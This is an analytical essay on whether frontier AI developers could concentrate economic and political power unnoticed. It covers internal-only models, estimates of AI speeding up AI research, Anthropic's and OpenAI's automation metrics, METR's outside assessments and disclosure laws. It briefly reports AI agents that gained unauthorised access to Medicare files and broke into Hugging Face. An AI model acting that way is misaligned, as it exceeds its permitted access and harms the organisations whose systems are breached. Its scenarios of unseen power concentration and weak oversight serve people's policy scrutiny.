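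Gates has asked Congress to act in its first 100 days. *My open letter to Congress about AI* proposes seven steps for members to take from January. In it, he calls the comparison of AI with personal computers "totally misleading" because AI can think like a human. His August essay, *The choices we make about AI now are critical* (2026), predicts that AI will be either the greatest equaliser ever invented or the worst source of injustice. Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* (2026) reports that he wants an international organisation alongside the new national institutions.

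Bill Gates's proposal to reserve some jobs for people would take some decisions about replacing workers away from companies. He told Axios in *Bill Gates wants to keep some jobs off-limits to AI* (2026) that some jobs might be reserved forever and others only until older workers retired, while professions such as medicine could use AI without handing over the work. The Michael Dukakis Institute, a think tank in Boston, points out that he doesn't know who would choose the jobs, by what criteria, or how anyone would stop companies from using machines anyway. An agency of experts might choose well, but it would have the same problem as Anthropic's trustees if no one could remove its members. An elected legislature could set and revise the list, though it would face pressure to protect the workers with the best lobbyists.

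Brookings, a research institute in Washington, also rejects leaving regulation entirely to industry, an idea it places "somewhere between naïveté and hubris". But a law made democratically can still regulate the wrong thing. Brookings criticises the EU's AI Act and parts of Biden's executive order for basing thresholds on computing power instead of actual risk.

### What the public thinks

Surveys measure perceived legitimacy, and the answers depend on what the pollster asks. In a Pew Research Center survey conducted in August 2024 and published in April 2025, 59% of American adults had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Government regulation is the obvious alternative, but 62% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively.

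In surveys by Gallup and Bentley University, the share of Americans who said they trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly rose from 21% in 2023 to 31% in 2025. People may have grown more comfortable with AI at the bank or the shop. The increase is weak evidence of trust in frontier developers, because the question covers any business that uses AI.

Survey questions that offer a choice get clearer answers. In spring 2025 Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, which promotes American technological leadership, asked Americans whether the country should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development, or develop AI as fast as possible even with fewer rules. Eighty per cent chose keeping the rules and 9% chose the fastest development. The question didn't specify who should write the rules, how much they would reduce growth or whether China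 would follow them, and some people might have answered differently if it had.

None of these surveys asked whether companies have the right to decide how much human work to replace. Someone can trust Anthropic to be careful and still think the decision belongs to Congress, or distrust every AI company and still think the government should stay out of it. A pollster could separate trust from legitimacy by asking who should decide, and then whether respondents would change their answer if that body made a choice they disliked.

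## Why the concentration could grow unnoticed

Pollsters can ask whether a company should have a certain power only if someone outside the company knows about it. Customers can judge a chatbot by using it, and reporters can compare its answers with a rival's, but neither can test a system that a company uses only internally. Power could also grow through visible changes that statisticians measure late or that look too small to matter.

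### A lead that customers never see

A developer's best system exists inside the company before anyone else can use it. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it in March 2023, according to Stix and colleagues. They also cite an Anthropic employee who said the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT appeared. Such delays can be wise, and OpenAI spent much of its six months making GPT-4 safer.

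Stix and colleagues expect internal deployment to become more attractive as models learn to do automated AI R&D, the research and engineering that produce better AI systems. AI researchers are a developer's scarcest and most valuable workers. If a new model could do half of their work, selling it would give rivals' researchers the same help. By keeping the model to itself, the developer would speed up only its own research and could build a better model sooner, which would speed up its research again.

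Some companies may never sell the models they build on the way to their final product. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, announced that its only product would be a safe superintelligence, meaning a system far more capable than people. If it keeps to that plan, nobody outside the company will use its earlier systems.

A developer can also improve its models by finding better training algorithms, without buying more computers. Researchers measure this progress as algorithmic efficiency, which rises when a developer needs less computing to train a model to a given standard. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training time needed to match OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 has since fallen 700-fold, or about 2.5-fold a year.

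A data centre that trains models three times as efficiently as it did last year looks the same from outside and uses the same amount of electricity. Outsiders have relied on chip orders and construction to predict when a company will make a large advance. Stix and colleagues think that an intelligence explosion produced by software might give them no warning. The company could then have the equivalent of millions of extra skilled workers, and could enter almost any industry before competitors or governments knew about its new capabilities.

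The least certain part of this account is the claim that developers would hold back their best models. OpenAI still spends far more than it earns, so it needs sales. But it could sell a good model and keep a better one for its researchers, earning money while keeping its lead.

### How far ahead insiders could get

Stix and colleagues work through an example. They start from an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples every year, so after t years it has grown by a factor of 3^t. They then imagine a company whose AI system speeds up its research so much that efficiency grows ninefold a year, or 9^t. To find how long the company needs for an ordinary year's progress, they solve

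9^t = 3

which gives t = 1/2, or six months. At the end of a year, outsiders who had projected the old trend would expect the company's algorithms to be three times as efficient as at the start, but they would be nine times as efficient. After two years the outsiders would expect a factor of 9, and the real one would be 81.

In this example the yearly multiplier triples, which Stix and colleagues call tripling the rate of progress. The speed of research only doubles, since the company does in six months what used to take twelve. If the speed tripled, efficiency would grow 27-fold a year. The difference matters because developers usually report how much faster their research has become, so a developer that reported a doubling would be describing a case like this one.

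Delaying the release of models would put insiders further ahead. Suppose, for illustration, that the length of the tasks a model can complete doubles every four months, and that a company releases each model twelve months after starting to use it. Its staff would always be three doublings ahead of its customers, so if the best model on sale could do a job that takes a person one day, the company's own model could do one that takes eight days.

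Actual delays seem to have been shorter. At the same pace, the six months before GPT-4's release would have put OpenAI's staff 2.8 times ahead. Anthropic began selling a Mythos-class model nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, which would have put its staff about 1.4 times ahead. But the gap depends on the pace of research as well as the delay. If the company's research sped up until capability doubled every two months, a twelve-month delay would leave insiders 64 times ahead. Customers would see nothing unusual for the first year, because they would still be receiving models from before the speedup.

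A model that can do tasks eight times as long doesn't give its owner eight times the power. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic may also have unreleased models of similar quality, in which case none would lead the others, but all three would still be ahead of the regulators, customers and journalists who have to judge them.

### Whether AI research is speeding itself up yet

When an AI system helps its developer build a better one, the better system can help with further research. Such feedback loops often weaken because researchers find the easy improvements first. In farming and semiconductors, for example, companies have needed more and more research effort to keep progress steady. So even AI that could do all of a researcher's job wouldn't necessarily cause an intelligence explosion.

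Cunningham and colleagues calculate how strong the loop would have to be for AI progress to keep accelerating with no extra staff or computing. They measure capability with an index from Epoch AI, which combines the results of many tests into one score. From past data they estimate that making algorithms 1% more efficient adds about 0.065 points to the score. They also estimate that 1% more research effort eventually makes algorithms 1% more efficient. A 1% improvement can therefore produce another one only if those 0.065 points raise research productivity by 1%. That is about 15% for each full point, which is the difference between the scores of Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

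Their estimate of the real effect is 9% a point. Anthropic's engineers reported in spring 2026 that Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than the model Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from using AI, and 16 successive gains of 9% multiply to about four. At 15% a point, the engineers would have been more than nine times as productive. At 9%, a 1% improvement in algorithms leads to a further improvement of about 0.6%, then 0.3%, and so on until the loop has added about 1.4% to the original 1%, so AI would speed up progress a good deal, but the acceleration would not sustain itself.

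The fourfold figure is the engineers' impression, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is too high. In a survey by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, technical workers reported becoming 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Even a twofold gain over 16 points would average only about 4% per point.

However, the 15% threshold is also uncertain. It assumes algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but Cunningham and colleagues also list a recent estimate of tenfold, by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, which covers every stage of building a model. With Ho's figure and the same growth in research effort, the threshold would fall to about 7%, below their 9%. I think AI research is probably not yet accelerating by itself, but the public evidence is too weak to rule it out.

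The loop may also have strengthened recently. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run its own coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, but it did not report the share itself. Cunningham and colleagues found no figures from any company for how much of its research budget it spends on running AI systems. The missing figures matter because a rise in this spending would be the first sign that a developer was replacing researchers with AI.

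Software progress may need more hardware than Stix and colleagues suppose. Some improvements to algorithms help only very large models, and researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing in 2024 on experiments and other work outside the final training of its models. If experiments limit progress, thousands of AI systems doing research would have to share the same chips, and their developer would have to build data centres that outsiders could see. Cunningham and colleagues count this possible limit among the best reasons to doubt that AI research will accelerate by itself.

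They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. AI might improve very quickly at tasks whose results a computer can check, such as making code run faster, and much more slowly at running a hospital. The public might notice little, because most products would improve at an ordinary pace. The company would also gain less power over the economy than Stix and colleagues fear, at least until its narrow systems discovered something more widely useful.

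### What one developer reports about itself

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, the model remains far from replacing research scientists and engineers. Anthropic's internal measures also showed no sustained doubling of the pace of development that it could attribute to AI. Stix and colleagues' example describes a doubling of pace, so Anthropic is in effect reporting that this had not happened at the company. Under Anthropic's wording, though, a brief doubling or one with several causes would not count. Anthropic had reached a similar conclusion about Claude Opus 5 in July.

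METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 before its release to assess whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR had ten business days to test the model's abilities through the API. Anthropic did not pay for the work, but it could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. Anthropic reports that outside testing supported its conclusion.

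Testing a model through an API can show what it can do, but to learn whether research has already sped up, METR would need records from inside the company, such as how long similar projects took before and after researchers began using the model. Anthropic has shared some such evidence. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic gave it a confidential document, including results from internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, for a review of the company's February 2026 risk report. This gave outsiders some chance of detecting a change, but METR could see only what Anthropic gave it, and everyone else has to trust METR's judgement.

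### Regulators and unions

Stix and colleagues also argue that the institutions that usually restrain companies would be too slow. A company run largely by AI could make decisions faster than a regulator could investigate them, and governments tend to write rules only after something has gone wrong. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT appeared, and gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models in August 2026. If capability doubled every four months, a rule that took 18 months to write would apply to models more than 20 times as capable as those its drafters had studied.

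Governments can move much faster when they already have the legal power, as the US order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed in June 2026. But officials issued that order because of something they had learned about a product on sale. They could not have issued one about a model they had never heard of, so not knowing about a model may be a bigger problem for regulators than acting slowly.

Workers also find it hard to bargain over AI systems that are not yet public. Film and television writers could bargain over AI in 2023 because they knew that studios wanted to use it. If a developer uses a system only internally, a union at an insurance company has nothing to negotiate until the system comes to market. The developer's own researchers now have great leverage, as OpenAI's staff showed when they forced the return of Sam Altman. They would lose that leverage as AI took over their work, and Stix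 and colleagues point out that a developer could train its AI systems not to strike.

AI could also make regulators faster. An official with a good model could check thousands of company documents in a day. In her interview with Qureshi, Rose Hadshar proposes giving several branches of government access to the best systems. Those systems would have to come from the companies the officials were checking, or from their rivals.

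### What official figures miss

Official figures could reveal a concentration of economic power, but often late. The US Census Bureau measures the largest firms' share of each industry's sales only once every five years. Its last count covered 2022, and ChatGPT was released on 30 November of that year. The next will cover 2027, and the bureau will publish the results over the following years.

Employment figures come out every month, but the first estimates can be far off. In September 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics announced that it had probably overcounted jobs in March of that year by 911,000. Its most detailed occupational figures combine surveys from three years, which hides sudden changes. If the number of invoice clerks held steady for two years and then fell by 30%, the three-year average would fall by only 10%. The Stanford study of young workers avoided this problem by using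 payroll records from ADP, but ADP is a private company and could stop sharing them.

Private companies in the United States generally don't have to publish accounts, which helps explain how an inflated figure for OpenAI's annualised revenue could circulate in 2026. Public companies reveal more, but not always about AI. Alphabet, for example, publishes quarterly results without giving separate profits for Gemini. Accounting rules also usually treat research spending as a cost of the year it occurs, so a model that a company keeps for itself may never appear among its assets. Investors would see a large research bill but could not tell whether the research had failed or produced the best AI system in the world.

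Gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of a country's output, largely leaves out free services because it is based on what people pay. If a tenant asks a free chatbot about her eviction notice instead of paying a lawyer $300, GDP falls by $300 although she still gets advice. The chatbot's owner also gains some influence over what she knows, which official statistics do not measure.

Cunningham and colleagues cite an experiment in which Erik Brynjolfsson and others asked people how much money they would accept to give up AI chatbots. The answers implied that chatbots are worth much more to their users than the companies earn from them. Revenue is therefore a poor guide to how much people have come to rely on these companies.

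Gaps in the figures are not evidence of hidden concentration. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. The simplest explanation is that AI had not yet changed most firms much. Someone who believes power is already concentrating unseen should be able to name a figure that would eventually show it, such as the Census Bureau's count for 2027.

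### Many small steps

People can also miss a change because each part of it looks minor. American employers with 100 or more workers must generally give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, but a company that shrinks just as much by not replacing people who leave doesn't have to. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission counted 616 deals worth over $1 million that Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft had made between 2010 and 2019 without having to report them in advance. Most were too small to require a report, and nobody outside the companies had seen the full list.

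Hadshar told Qureshi how steps like these might lead to extreme concentration without a coup. In her example, the United States still holds elections, but small groups inside the parties choose the candidates with AI systems owned by large technology companies. The systems are biased towards candidates who approve of those companies. Nobody has a job, so candidates compete to offer the most generous payments, and voters accept this because they are getting richer. Meanwhile a few oligarchs decide the country's foreign policy and what it invests in.

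It is hard to say when voters in this example should have objected. A party that uses AI to sort applications from would-be candidates saves its volunteers a lot of reading, and someone without a job would welcome a bigger state payment. But the example depends on many things going wrong together. The bias would be much easier to find if the parties used competing systems with different biases, or if reporters tested the systems with invented candidates.

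Hadshar worries that reporters might also depend on AI. She expects there to be so much information, changing so quickly, that journalists and judges will need AI to identify what deserves their attention. Suppose a reporter uses a model to choose which of 500 new government contracts to investigate. If the model ranks its owner's contract slightly too low, the reporter may never read it, and she won't know what she has missed. She could guard against this by reading a few contracts chosen at random.

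By the time people notice a concentration of power, it may be hard to reverse. Hadshar points out that rivals helped end earlier tyrannies. Other countries conquered Nazi Germany, and the Soviet Union collapsed after failing to keep up with countries that ran their economies differently. A single dominant power would have no rivals. She also thinks AI systems might be able to enforce an agreement between several powers forever, though she isn't sure this is possible. Smaller changes can be hard to undo too. A benefits office that replaced most of its caseworkers with AI could hire them back the next year, but after twenty years few people would remember how to do the job.

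Hadshar admits that if AI stopped improving now, she would expect only a moderate concentration of power, within the historical range. She also thinks AI might help ordinary people organise faster than they ever have, which could make the majority more powerful.

### What came to light in 2025 and 2026

AI companies have sometimes known important things before governments or the public did. In August 2026 OpenAI learned that one of its agents had gained access to files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but it did not tell the Australian government until September. Until then, officials had to rely on their own systems to detect the access. Outsiders also did not learn how good OpenAI's unreleased mathematics model was until the company chose to publish its work.

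The Medicare case only partly supports Stix and colleagues, because the agent's access was a security incident that did not reveal a hidden advance in capability, and OpenAI reported it. In July the company had taken days to notice that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, so outsiders can overestimate what a company knows about its own systems. A law requiring OpenAI to report everything it knew would not have helped until it noticed the break-in.

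The strongest evidence that companies aren't hiding their automation is how eagerly they advertise it. Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its AI research Claude leads, and it reported that its engineers each merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. OpenAI mentioned the 100-fold increase in its internal use of coding models in a product launch post. Seeming to have the fastest research helps a company attract investors, customers and staff, so for now companies are more likely to exaggerate their progress than to hide it. That would change if a company earned more from using its best models than from selling them, or if it expected publicity to bring regulation.

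Employees also speak out. Jacob Coxon spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large amount of text. Sharma and Monalisa report that when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he said neither company was acting responsibly and accused the industry of "gambling with our ...". Some researchers publicly agreed with parts of his warning while still working at Anthropic.

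But Coxon was warning about a race that the companies were already running in public. An employee who revealed a secret model would probably be breaking a confidentiality agreement and might lose valuable shares. Fewer people might also be able to reveal it. Stix and colleagues consider the possibility that only a company's leaders, or a few trusted researchers, would have access to its best system. If that system did most of the research, hardly anyone would be left to resign in protest.

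Data centres are much harder to hide than models. Epoch AI tracks the largest ones with satellite images and building permits, and neighbours notice them too. Cunningham and colleagues cite *The Economist*'s count of at least 20 American projects stopped by local opposition in the first three months of 2026. But a satellite image can't show whether the chips inside are serving customers or running experiments. A developer could move much of its computing from customers to research in a day, and outsiders might notice only slower answers or tighter limits on use. The cloud provider that owned the building might know more, and a government could ask it.

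## Measurements and disclosure rules that would make it visible

A government can ask a cloud provider how a developer uses its chips, but it has to know which figures to ask for, and customers can't supply most of them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that public benchmarks, which test what models can do, don't reveal how much AI is speeding up AI development. Evidence of that speedup has to come from inside the companies.

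Anthropic has released some of this information. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports the company's estimate of how much of its own research Claude leads, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives an outside estimate of how much faster the company's models are improving. The table lists these estimates with six other measurements. A measurement gives early warning if it would change before a developer had gained much power over other people, and late warning if it would change only afterwards.

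| Measurement | Latest value | Who holds the data | Warning | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI research done by AI | Claude led 26% of Anthropic's in August 2026 | The developer | Early | Count many small tasks, or loosen the meaning of "lead" |
| Speed-up of research | Anthropic's models improved about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 | The developer | Early | Choose a slow period for comparison, or tests that suit the model |
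| Gap between internal and released models | Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026 | The developer | Early | Describe a finished model as an experiment |
| Ownership of computing | No official count of owners; world capacity equalled about 17 million H100 chips at the end of 2025 | Chip makers, cloud providers and developers | Early | Rent through partners |
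| Developers' share of profits | None yet: OpenAI and Anthropic both made operating losses in the third quarter of 2026 | Developers and tax offices; investors, if the company is listed | Late | Spend the profit on research, or let a partner earn it |
| Revenue per employee | About $13.6 million a year at Anthropic, if it has 5,000 staff | The developer; investors, if listed | Fairly late | Replace employees with contractors |
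| Labour share | 52.8% in the United States, second quarter of 2026 | Government statisticians | Late | Hard for any one company |
| Political spending | $5.79 million on federal lobbying by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, third quarter of 2026 | Election and lobbying authorities | Between the two | Give through nonprofits that don't name their donors |

Developers hold most of the early measurements, and public bodies hold most of the late ones. A finance ministry that tracked only the labour share might learn a year late that a profession had lost its income, and still wouldn't know which company had gained it. The early measurements are harder to interpret, because a developer could automate its research and never turn the results into power over anyone.

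Revenue per employee can be misleading. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $68 billion at an annual rate, or $13.6 million per employee if we assume a staff of 5,000. If the company moved 1,000 of those people to a contractor, the figure would rise to $17 million even though the same people were doing the same work. It would also rise if Anthropic raised its prices.

The American government used to collect some of the data on computing. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report the location and total computing power of any very large computing cluster they acquired, until Donald Trump cancelled the order.

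### How much of its research Claude leads

Anthropic's measurement, the R&D Automation Index, uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI takes no part in the work, to AL5, where AI works without people. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task while a person directs it closely. At AL4, it does most of the task from a general instruction and a person supervises. If a researcher told Claude to find out why a training run kept failing and fix it, then checked the result that evening, the work would be AL4. If she had to suggest each thing to try, it would be AL3.

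The company used its own models to rate records of its work, including Slack messages, on this scale. By its count, the share of work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5.

At least 64% of the work was therefore at AL3, one step below the level that counts toward the index. Rating models have to use judgement to tell AL3 from AL4. If they moved one in ten of the AL3 tasks up to AL4, the index would rise by more than six points without any change in the work. A newer Claude might read the same Slack message differently from an older one, so part of any rise could come from the change of rater. The records also change as agents take over, because an agent writes down every step it takes and a researcher may not write down a good idea.

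The result also depends on how Anthropic weights the tasks. Suppose that, out of 100 tasks, Claude leads 26 that would each take a person one hour, and people lead 74 that take ten hours each. Claude then leads 26% of the tasks but about 3% of the hours.

A 26% share of the work doesn't translate directly into speed. If Claude did that 26% instantly and nothing else changed, the research would take 74% as long, making it about 1.35 times as fast. Claude also helps with work that people lead, so the true gain could be larger, but the index doesn't measure it.

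An outside check would start from the raw records, including any work the index left out. A rival company's model and reviewers who hadn't seen Claude's ratings would rate the same random sample of tasks. An estimate of 26% would have a margin of error of about six percentage points with 200 tasks and about two with 2,000. The smaller sample could confirm the rise from under 1%, but tracking the index from month to month would take the larger one. Whenever Anthropic changed its rating model, the new model would have to re-rate the old records.

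Campbell (2026) writes in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that other laboratories could reproduce the index if third parties validated it. Yeni Şafak's *Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic AI research* reports that Anthropic has urged other laboratories to publish similar figures. Without those figures, the public can't tell whether Anthropic is unusual or merely more open than its rivals.

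The company also disclosed that about 6% of its computing for AI R&D went to safety work, as did about 12% of its computing for research driven by AI. Those figures cover one week in July. A company can choose a week that looks good, so a regular report would need to cover randomly chosen weeks.

### OpenAI's research intern

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't include a success rate, so it might cover a system that finishes a three-day task once in five attempts as well as one that finishes nine times out of ten.

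The best-known figure in the announcement is that by mid-August OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. A workday is eight hours, so this comes to about 25 hours of agent time for each day a person works, or roughly one agent per researcher running day and night. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that the figure shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Six hours spent on a useless experiment add as much to the total as six hours spent on a good one.

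Success rates are more informative. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them, and the rates generally rose between January and July. However, people had to step in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI also excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. If agents completed 40 of 100 tasks, failed 20 and had uncertain outcomes on the other 40, the reported success rate would be 67%, though only 40 tasks had clearly succeeded.

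OpenAI acknowledges some of these limits. It calls its measurements preliminary and says that counts of code and experiments are easy to collect but hard to interpret, partly because it also has much more computing power than it did in 2025. One of its less prominent findings may be more reliable, because nobody had a reason to push the numbers up or down. Researchers now ask for help less often in one of the main internal support channels. Several teams that held office hours for people with broken experiments saw attendance fall, and one of them ended its sessions and worked on other improvements instead.

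To check the claim, outsiders would need research tasks that OpenAI's system had never encountered, with records of how long skilled people took to do them. They would have to set the pass mark in advance and count every attempt and human correction. They would also need OpenAI's own logs, since good results on these tasks wouldn't show whether the company's research had become faster.

### What outsiders found inside Anthropic

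METR tried to answer that harder question at Anthropic. Over 11 weeks between August and October 2026, a small team examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on staff and training compute, and internal surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the main result, that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a likely range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. The result is close to the doubled pace of research in Stix and colleagues' hypothetical example.

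*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and that it fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which AI may learn much faster than the rest of a researcher's job.

METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, according to Lorica. If that means 80% of the extra pace, AI accounts for 0.72 of the additional 0.9, and the models would have improved about 1.7 times as fast with AI's help alone. So Anthropic's September statement that it had seen no sustained doubling attributable to AI could be accurate, though readers would probably have taken it to mean there was much less acceleration.

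Anthropic's public and private accounts differed in a similar way. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and said the overall speedup had plausibly exceeded two. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

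Staff estimates of their own productivity were a poor guide to how fast the models were improving. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that people using Anthropic's best internal model felt about 12 times as productive as without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Yet the models were improving only about twice as fast, perhaps because a programmer who writes code in minutes still waits days for an experiment to finish. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic's use of such surveys when it found that an earlier risk report relied on a small sample and had counted one missing answer as a "no".

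The public can't check most of METR's work. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could disclose only that there were redactions and whether its conclusions depended on them. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR takes no payment for such work, though the companies give it free use of their models. So outsiders get the judgement of a fairly independent group, which is much better than the company's word, but not the reasons for it.

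### What the law makes developers report

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and have revenue above $500 million a year. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, including risk from models they use only internally. When they release a model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and describe how much outside evaluators were involved.

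Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the company must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The public can't read these summaries because SB 53 exempts them from the state's public records law. The company must also report critical safety incidents to the office, normally within 15 days, and from 2027 the office will publish anonymised information about them each year.

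SB 53 defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident involving something like a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that has escaped control. A model would not cause a catastrophe under this definition merely by doubling the pace of a company's research or putting every invoice clerk in California out of work.

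New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and resembles California's law. Developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report safety incidents within 72 hours to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. They will also have to register and name their main owners, which is one of the few duties in these laws that concern economic power. Illinois has passed its own frontier AI law, SB 315.

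The penalties are small for companies of this size. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter. Bad publicity and possible lawsuits probably matter more. SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which gives a company some reason to keep its public and private reports consistent.

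The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models to document how they trained and tested each model, including the computing and energy they used. They must give this documentation to the EU's AI Office when it asks, but the public receives only a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also notify the Commission, assess systemic risks and report serious incidents. The office can now fine developers who don't comply with its requests, and it can test a model itself, with access to source code if necessary.

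European law defines systemic risk broadly enough to include harm to "society as a whole", so officials could in principle ask how a model affects elections or jobs. The voluntary code that most leading developers have signed concentrates on weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, the last of which is the most closely related to political power.

Internal models are a weak point in the European rules. The preamble to the EU AI Act says its duties shouldn't apply to a model used purely for a company's internal processes, if those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A developer might claim this exemption for a model that only did research, though the Commission could reply that the research was essential to the next product. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 laws and bills in the United States and Europe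 and found that, in most of them, officials could read the word "deploy" as covering internal use. Judges haven't settled the question, so it would be safer for the law to cover internal use explicitly.

Competition law addresses economic power more directly. In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to provide information about their partnerships. Its staff report a year later disclosed that cloud companies had secured shares of the developers' revenue and commitments from the developers to spend invested money on the investors' own computing. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires designated gatekeepers to tell the Commission about every planned purchase of a digital business, however small. That would expose the kind of unreported deals the FTC counted in 2021. The original gatekeepers included Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft but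 not OpenAI or Anthropic.

The companies say they want more of this regulation. OpenAI said in its September post that developers should be required to publicly track their progress towards AI that improves itself. Amodei set out principles for federal legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). According to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei treats these principles as a minimum and opposes a federal law that would broadly override state laws.

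### Who checks the reports

Two California bills introduced in 2025 concern who would check such reports. SB 813, as first proposed, would let the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models, and a certified developer would gain some protection in lawsuits over harm. AB 1405 would require anyone who audits AI systems under state law to enrol with a state agency, which would publish a register of auditors and take complaints about them. Neither bill would give the public information about developers' profits or political influence.

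Certification can go wrong when companies choose and pay their certifiers. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate their mortgage securities and could take their business elsewhere if they disliked the ratings. The agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later collapsed. Companies that signed the White House Accord will also choose and pay their own auditors. A register like AB 1405's would help expose bad auditors, but having the state assign auditors to companies and collect the fees itself would help more.

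In September 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside the companies with access like that of employees (*Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*, The Business Times, 2026). Anthropic's evaluators will come from several organisations and have access to internal processes, systems and data, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said publicly that METR's autumn assessment was separate from this plan.

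The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at least two inspectors at most US nuclear power plant sites. It gives them free access to the plant and moves them on within seven years so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect. The agency can also shut a plant down. By contrast, an AI company that hosted outside evaluators could end the arrangement or redact their findings unless a law prevented it.

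An inspector can have access without being independent. Carmen Segarra worked for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York as an examiner inside Goldman Sachs. After the New York Fed dismissed her in 2012, she said her superiors had pressed her to soften a finding about how Goldman handled conflicts of interest, and in 2014 she released recordings of meetings. The New York Fed denied her account, and a court dismissed her lawsuit. Whoever was right, evaluators inside an AI company would face the same temptation to stay on good terms with their hosts, so they would need the right to publish disagreements without permission from the company or their own managers.

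### Employees and investors

Employees know things that evaluators may not think to ask about. SB 53 protects workers whose jobs include assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, federal authorities or a manager who can investigate. Large developers must also give these workers an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates on the company's response.

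An accountant who discovered that her company was keeping its best model secret to corner a market wouldn't have that protection. Other California law protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be illegal, but keeping a model secret usually isn't illegal. These rules mostly protect reports to officials, not interviews with journalists, and contracts can discourage both. In 2024 reporters discovered that departing OpenAI employees risked losing shares they had already earned unless they promised not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the practice after it became public.

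When Anthropic listed its shares in November, its employees gained another protection, because federal law bars listed companies from punishing staff who report suspected securities fraud. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, also pays informants 10% to 30% of large fines that result from their information. Both provisions could help an employee who can show that a company lied to investors about the pace of its research, but neither covers concerns that a company is growing too powerful if it has told investors the truth.

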